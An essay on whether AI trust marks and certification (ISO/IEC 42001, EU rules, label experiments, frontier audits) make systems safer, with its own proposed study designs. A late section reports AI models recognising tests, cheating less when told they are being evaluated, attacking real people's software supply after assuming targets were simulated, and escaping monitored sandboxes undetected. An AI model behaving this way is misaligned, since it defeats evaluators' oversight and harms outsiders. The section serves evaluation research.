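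An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate won't show that a company complies with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when they take effect. In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a separate standard on how providers of these systems should organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises that standard, regulators will start by assuming that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI in general, carries no such presumption.

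CEPA expects companies to adopt both, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If the cost of consultants and auditors keeps small vendors out, the lack of a certificate will partly reflect a vendor's size, and buyers who treat it as a warning would turn away some careful small firms.

Other governments have left more to companies. The United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Its standards agency, NIST, publishes a framework for managing AI risks, but there is no official certificate for following it. Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators, Japan's AI law mainly promotes the technology, and Singapore favours voluntary governance and testing.

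In the US, *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, suggested that certification could help create a market for trustworthy AI. It added that if Congress created "safe harbors", which protect companies from some legal claims, certification could be a way to qualify for them.

NTIA's main model was Energy Star, which it credited with substantial savings of energy and money based on the programme's own figures. The comparison doesn't account for the weak independent evidence for the energy savings, or for Energy Star's measured threshold, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have. NTIA recognised that a new AI certificate would struggle to gain enough credibility, so it proposed building on existing metrics where possible and publishing how the evaluation works.

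### Whether a label makes people trust an AI system

Companies have a reason to pay for a mark only if customers respond to it. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether people respond to the Digital Trust Label. They interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and then surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population by age and sex. Each respondent picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, screening job applicants or approving a loan). They rated each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned it.

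| Average rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The gains were small to medium, at 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, and larger where more was at stake. People still trusted a labelled AI system that makes serious decisions less than an unlabelled one that recommends songs or routes.

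The survey had no control group, and people asked to give a second rating just after reading about a label can guess that the researchers expect a higher rating. Scharowski and colleagues therefore probably overestimated the label's effect.

The label also didn't cover everything the interviewees wanted to know. Only two of the 12 thought the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected. One suggested adding a measure of how often the AI is right, and some worried that a label without one could lead to "blind trust".

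*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design that randomly assigned people to see a system with or without a label. In the first two experiments, the system was MyJob, an invented AI that decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. The label was either a simple seal or a more detailed one listing the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The last two columns show how much higher ratings were with the label, on scales from 1 to 7.

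| Experiment | People | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same system, label and recruitment method. This suggests how much results can vary between small samples of volunteers recruited through social media. The third experiment, which used a much larger sample that roughly matched the British population, found the smallest effect. The gain in intention to use was about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the Swiss result.

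The third experiment also included invented systems that recommend music and television series. The label worked about as well for these as for job and university applications. This conflicts with the Swiss finding that labels matter more when the stakes are high.

De Almeida and colleagues tested the label under favourable conditions. People who saw it also read that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria from the EU's expert group. In the third experiment, people who saw an unlabelled system read that it "has not received a certification label". Makers of real uncertified products don't advertise this, so some of the measured gap may be a reaction to a statement that buyers wouldn't normally see.

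That experiment also tested how a label affects competitors. Each person rated two systems, in varying order, and one of them never had a label. People who had rated a labelled system gave the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, against 4.21 from people who had seen no label. They also intended to use it less (3.03 against 3.32). A mark can therefore take customers away from uncertified firms even when it contains no information about them. This is useful if the uncertified systems are worse, but unfair to a small vendor whose system is better.

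Other research has found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online study by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This fits the earlier finding about web seals, that doubts about the issuer spread to the service. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling practices, also cites earlier research in which labels didn't increase trust in every setting.

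Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through their online bank. The study compared a human adviser with three versions of a robo-advisor (software that invests money automatically), including one with no assurance and one with a certificate from a reliable agency for unbiased processes.

The remaining version came with a much stronger guarantee, formal verification. An ordinary test tries a limited number of cases, while formal verification is a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. For a robo-advisor, it could prove that the software will recommend a low-risk portfolio to every customer who wants to avoid risk, whatever their other answers. If the proof fails, the method can produce an example of a customer whom the software would treat wrongly.

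Tausch and colleagues found that neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the proven advisor, at €65,000 against €50,000, but they treat this only as a descriptive difference. Learning that the investment had succeeded or failed then changed people's trust much more.

Wischnewski and colleagues similarly found that people understood verification seals the least, although they wanted verification the most. Buyers therefore don't reliably reward the marks that rest on the best evidence, so companies have less reason to pay for a strict one. A company could gain more from a simple seal that people recognise.

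One possible explanation for the mixed results is a tipping point that Tausch and colleagues describe from earlier research. A label raises trust in a system that people doubt, but adds little once they find the system trustworthy enough. That would explain why the Swiss label had a larger effect for medical diagnosis and loans than for music and maps, but not why the British experiment found no such difference.

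### What happens when the labelled system is bad

A label that increases trust helps users only if the systems that carry it deserve more trust. Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor de Almeida and colleagues could test whether labeled systems deserve more trust, because the systems in their studies were imaginary.

Suppose that people decide correctly 70% of the time on their own, while a good AI system is right 90% of the time and a bad one 50%. Suppose also that a label raises the share of users who follow a system's advice from 40% to 55%, whether the system is good or bad. Among 1,000 users of the good system, the label leads 150 more to follow its advice, and 30 more decide correctly. Among 1,000 users of the bad one, 30 fewer decide correctly. If half the labeled systems are bad, the gains and losses cancel out.

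OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises the results of an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The experiment varied between participants whether the system had a certificate and whether it was reliable.

Before anyone had used the system, the average trust rating was 3.53 with the certificate and 3.19 without it. People were also slightly less watchful with the certificate (3.67 against 3.87). They couldn't yet know whether the system was reliable, so the certificate raised early trust in unreliable systems as much as in reliable ones.

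After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on their trust. A certified system that performed badly fell further below people's expectations than an uncertified one, and this disappointment reduced their trust in it. But people using an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate.

The damage from a misleading certificate was therefore temporary, but only because people could compare the system's advice with what they saw for themselves. Many users of AI can't make that comparison. An applicant rejected by ranking software doesn't find out whether a better system would have led to an interview, and the employer never meets the good candidates it missed. In these cases, a certificate could lead people to keep trusting a bad system for years.

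Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons, with accuracy scores instead of certificates, to study how people choose among AI systems of different quality. In each of 30 rounds, 330 people judged a photograph of a skin mark, a loan application or a hotel review that might be fake. They could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned about ten cents for each correct answer.

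Good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while people deciding alone were expected to be right about 55% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw no information about the systems, and others saw each system's test accuracy. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system can do well in a test and fail on real cases.

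What a high score is worth therefore depends on how many bad systems are on the market:

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score | Chance that one of them is good | Chance that its answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 good, 1 bad | 88% | 81% |
| 6 | 4 good, 2 bad | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 1 good, 3 bad | 25% | 34% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time should defer to a high-scoring system in the first two markets, but ignore the score and decide alone in the last one.

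People without any information used the AI systems too little when most were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned only slowly from their results. Those who saw the scores mostly avoided the bad systems and earned much more in the first two markets, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. When nine of the ten systems were bad, the scores helped less, and people also became worse at using them. The scores changed which systems people picked but not how often they used AI.

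Erlei and colleagues gave another group complete information, including which systems would fail on real cases. These people avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about a fifth less than they could have. Complete information helped people choose between AI systems but didn't remove their reluctance to rely on them.

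The accuracy scores worked because every system had to show one and a low score always meant a bad system. A voluntary certificate has neither advantage, since good systems can go without one. If bad systems are as likely as good ones to be certified, a buyer who picks a certified system in the market with six bad ones has a 40% chance of getting a good one, the same as picking at random. In these experiments, the researchers decided how closely a label or score matched a system's real quality. For ISO/IEC 42001 and the other marks on sale, the match depends on which companies apply and what they change to pass.

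## What the record of other labels predicts for AI trust marks

ISO/IEC 42001 is new, so researchers have had little time to follow the firms certified to it. Older labels are the best available guide to the likely effects of ISO/IEC 42001 and competing AI trust marks. They support some fairly specific predictions that anyone with the right records could check within a few years.

### Sales before safety

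An AI vendor that earns ISO/IEC 42001 certification will probably gain customers before its systems become safer. American plants grew faster after ISO 9000 certification without a significant change in their operations, and Indian software exporters sold more without lowering their costs. If AI follows that pattern, certified vendors will win more contracts within a year or so, but their systems' error rates will change no more than those of similar uncertified vendors' systems. The extra sales should be largest for little-known vendors in crowded markets.

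The injury studies are the best reason to doubt this. American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 seem to have cut injuries and illnesses by 20%, although that standard sets no level of performance either. Canadian firms with audited safety systems also improved more than similar firms. A vendor that has to test its software for bias may likewise find and fix some. If it does this while preparing for the audit, its safety would improve before its sales do.

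But employers lose money when workers are injured, while a vendor loses nothing when its hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant. Responsible Care similarly seems to have reduced accidents, which cost its members money, but not pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore reduce failures that lose a vendor its customers, such as data leaks, more than it reduces harm to outsiders. If researchers find equal gains in both, the injury studies are a better guide to AI trust marks than the ISO 9001 studies.

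### Early and late holders

Vendors that certify in the first few years will probably turn out better than those that certify later. Early adopters of ISO 9000 seem to have done better than late ones, among both medical device plants and listed American companies. To check this for AI, researchers could test the products of vendors that certified in 2025 and those that certify in 2028, each a year after certification, and compare the results with those of uncertified vendors of similar size tested at the same date.

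Early AI certificates may be worth less than early ISO 9000 ones, though, because the rules for certifiers came out only in 2025. Some vendors may also have applied early because they had the most to prove, as the more polluting chemical firms did when they joined Responsible Care. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems will take effect in 2027 and 2028. Uncertified vendors will then have to do much of what certified ones do, so late certificate holders' lead over them could shrink even if the holders take the standard seriously.

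### Scores at the pass line

If an AI mark sets a minimum score for accuracy, many systems will probably score just above it, as refrigerators bunched at Energy Star's threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns of the same tendency, known as Goodhart's law, in which firms work on a measure once it becomes a target and neglect what it was meant to measure. Researchers could check for this by testing certified systems on new questions about the same kind of work. If the scores fall sharply, the developers prepared for the test without improving the product much.

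A cluster of scores at the pass mark could also come from luck. If the pass mark is 90% on a test of 200 questions, a system with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 23% chance of passing. If its maker may try three times with fresh questions, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 54% without any change to the system. A scheme would therefore have to limit attempts or publish failures.

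Bunching at the threshold may be weaker than for refrigerators, because an AI mark would probably cover bias and security as well as accuracy, and appliances with more than one requirement bunched less tightly. The threshold may also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. Most systems would then pass easily without clustering at the threshold, and the mark would not distinguish between them.

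### Lenient certifiers

Where vendors choose among competing certifiers and pay them, audits will probably become more lenient over time. Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors, and false readings were common. If so, certifiers' records would show pass rates rising without a matching improvement in the products, and vendors switching certifiers most often after a bad audit.

Pass rates can also rise without auditors becoming more lenient, because consultants learn what auditors want and applicants arrive better prepared. Only a second auditor repeating some of the work could show which explanation is right. Auditors also won't necessarily become more lenient over time. Who paid made little difference to audits of supplier factories, probably because the brands stayed in control. Banks and governments that buy AI could keep similar control by naming the certifiers they accept. Small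 businesses that buy a chatbot online can't do this, so leniency should appear first in the marks aimed at them.

### Certificates for systems that change

All these predictions treat an AI system like a factory or a refrigerator, but a vendor can replace the model inside its product overnight. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". A vendor that updates its model every six weeks will release eight or nine versions between yearly checks.

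A system can also become more dangerous while its model stays the same. Suppose an assessor tests a shop's chatbot when it can only answer questions, and the shop later connects it to the payment system. The chatbot's mistakes can now lead to wrong refunds as well as wrong answers.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when their conditions no longer hold. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. Auditors would review aspects that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, and each major release or serious incident as it happened. They would also use automated checks to detect changes in the system's behaviour.

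There is no agreement yet on which changes to an AI product should suspend its certificate. Suspending it after every update gives the vendor a reason to delay security fixes, but if only large updates count, many small ones can add up to a different product. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem only because it covers the vendor's procedure for approving updates, not the product.

### Systems that recognise a test

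Even a careful test of the right version can mislead. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The laboratories measured correctly, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by fitting the cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

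AI models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before release, reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

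There is less evidence on whether models that consider this possibility also behave differently because of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A certifier that allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs would therefore have passed Fable 5.2 only when the model was told about the test. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

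Anthropic has its own measure of evaluation awareness, based on readings of the model's internal state. In 43% of audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Earlier models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI could not rule out that evaluation awareness had affected their behaviour.

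The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because people designed its software to make the car look cleaner, and it always did. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and this may not make it look better. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked even though, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real problem even if the model thought it was in a simulation. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour.

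Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test. AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and models identified it as a possible test much less often. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Certifiers of ordinary products seldom have such access.

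Watching an AI system in use is the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road, and it is getting harder too. AISI had models try to break out of a weakly protected simulated test environment while a monitor checked only their actions. Of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made, 45% succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

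### A handful of developers

A label is most useful for telling firms apart when there are many of them and buyers know little about each. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and several of them already hold ISO/IEC 42001. Once all the leading developers have a certificate, customers can't use it to choose between them, so any benefit would have to come from certification making the developers safer.

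Having so few firms also makes the effect hard to measure. Suppose three of six developers had a mark, and each of them had fewer incidents than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to pick three firms out of six, so chance alone would produce this perfect result one time in 20.

Auditors face a related difficulty, because one client can supply a large part of an auditor's income. In financial auditing, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from one client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier developers could stay below that level. The older evidence applies better to the many companies that build hiring software, chatbots and medical tools on top of the leading models.

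### How many firms a study needs

Even with many firms, serious incidents may be too rare for a study to detect a benefit. The standard formula for comparing two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of firm-years needed in each group, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. p₁ is the share of uncertified firms that have an incident in a year, and p₂ is the same share for certified firms. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the mark does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

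If 10% of uncertified firms have an incident each year and the mark prevents a fifth of them, p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.08. The formula then gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200. The number rises steeply as incidents become rarer:

| Uncertified firms with an incident each year | Certified firms, if the mark prevents a fifth | Firm-years needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
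| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 350,000 |

Researchers can follow 1,600 firms for two years instead of 3,200 for one, but the second year adds less information than the first because a firm that had an incident last year is more likely than others to have one this year. At a 1% annual incident rate, collecting enough data for both groups from six frontier developers would take more than 11,000 years.

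Researchers therefore need outcomes that are more common than disasters. Brundage and colleagues note that in aviation and similar industries, near-misses often give early warning of failures. Counting near-misses would let researchers run much smaller studies, provided that vendors with fewer near-misses also have fewer serious incidents. Error rates on a test are better still, because every vendor has an error rate to compare.

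### The case for and against auditing frontier developers

Most proposals for the leading developers go well beyond ISO/IEC 42001. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information, and to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. They describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
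|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own statements, plus a few weeks of tests | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Mostly direct evidence, which the auditor gathers over months | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access and monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Several audit teams, with checks designed to defeat deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

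They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, soon, for the most advanced. The top two are not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues mainly argue that a developer judging its own model also wants to release it, which pressures its safety staff to approve it. Outsiders have no launch date to meet and may notice what insiders have stopped questioning. The paper also applies Akerlof's argument to AI, since a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less. As evidence that outside testing improves safety, it cites tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. These cases show that outside testing can change a product, but they don't show how many of the problems the developers would have found themselves.

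*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for a narrower check of whether developers follow the rules many of them have written for handling dangerous capabilities. Such reviews would probably increase compliance and reassure outsiders and the company's own board. But because the company writes the rules, it could pass by setting loose ones, much as a firm chooses its own objectives under ISO 45001.

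The same paper lists drawbacks. Reviewers could leak sensitive information, reviews would take time and money, and employees might censor themselves. A mistaken pass could create a false sense of security, as happened at Jensen Farms. Brundage and colleagues add that if participation is partial, responsible developers bear a burden that their rivals avoid. Few people are available to do the work, as they estimate that specialised evaluators have only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

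Auditor independence is the weakest part of current practice. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR drafted it and approved the final version. Working unpaid removes the conflict of interest that fees create, but an evaluator that wants access to the next model still has a reason not to offend the developer.

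Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and an official body that can revoke auditors' accreditation. They also want research into ways to pay auditors without the money coming from the company under audit. These ideas fit the Gujarat results well. But some of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business if developers adopted it.

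NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) called compulsory certification impractical for AI systems in general. Many commenters supported licences for high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Others feared that licences would protect big companies from new competitors. A voluntary scheme avoids that risk, but it lets the worst developers stay out.

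### What insurers could add

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers might pay the auditors and charge businesses less if they use audited models. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed an underwriting standard along these lines.

An insurer's discount doesn't show that an audit makes anyone safer, because careful firms make fewer claims whether or not the audit changed them. As with Cyber Essentials, insurers would have to share their claims records to settle whether the audit itself makes firms safer.

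Insurance also covers only part of the problem. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A policy that pays at most $10 million gives the insurer no reason to care whether a disaster would cost $20 million or $20 billion.

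### A study that could separate sorting from improvement

The most practical place to test AI marks is among companies that build products on other firms' models. Suppose a government or a large insurer offered to pay to certify 600 vendors of hiring software and customer-service chatbots. A lottery would choose 300 to start at once, and the rest would wait a year. Because all 600 would have applied, a difference between the two groups that year couldn't be explained by safer vendors being more likely to apply.

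Researchers would test every product before announcing the lottery's results, and again a year later. They would buy access as ordinary customers so that vendors couldn't give them special treatment. They would build the test from real tasks with the names removed, to make the test harder for the AI to recognise. With 300 vendors in each group, the study could detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations in error rates, similar to the fall in pollution in Gujarat. If earlier scores predicted later ones well (a correlation of 0.7), it could detect a difference of about 0.16.

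The same study could test the auditors. Half of the vendors in each group would choose their own certifier, as they do now. The other half would be randomly assigned a certifier, who would be paid a fixed fee from a central fund, as in the Gujarat model. A second team would re-check a sample of audits from both halves. For example, it could rerun a vendor's bias test to see if the result matched the one on file, or check that the version in use was the one management had approved.

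All 600 vendors would report incidents under the same rules. Their customers would report separately, which would show whether certified vendors were disclosing a larger share of their incidents. The study would still be too small to detect an effect on rare disasters. Vendors waiting for certification might start preparing early, which would make the certificate look less useful than it was. The results would apply only to vendors willing to enter a lottery.

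With so few frontier developers, researchers would have to randomise safeguards within each company. Suppose six developers each listed 20 safeguards, such as controls on who can copy a model or filters against requests for help with weapons. Auditors would examine ten at random in each company, without announcing which ones in advance. A year later, a different team would check all 20. If 40% of the unaudited safeguards had a fault, the study could detect a fall to about 18% among the audited ones. A company might neglect the other ten, which would exaggerate the benefit of auditing, so the second team would also need to compare those ten with their condition at the start.
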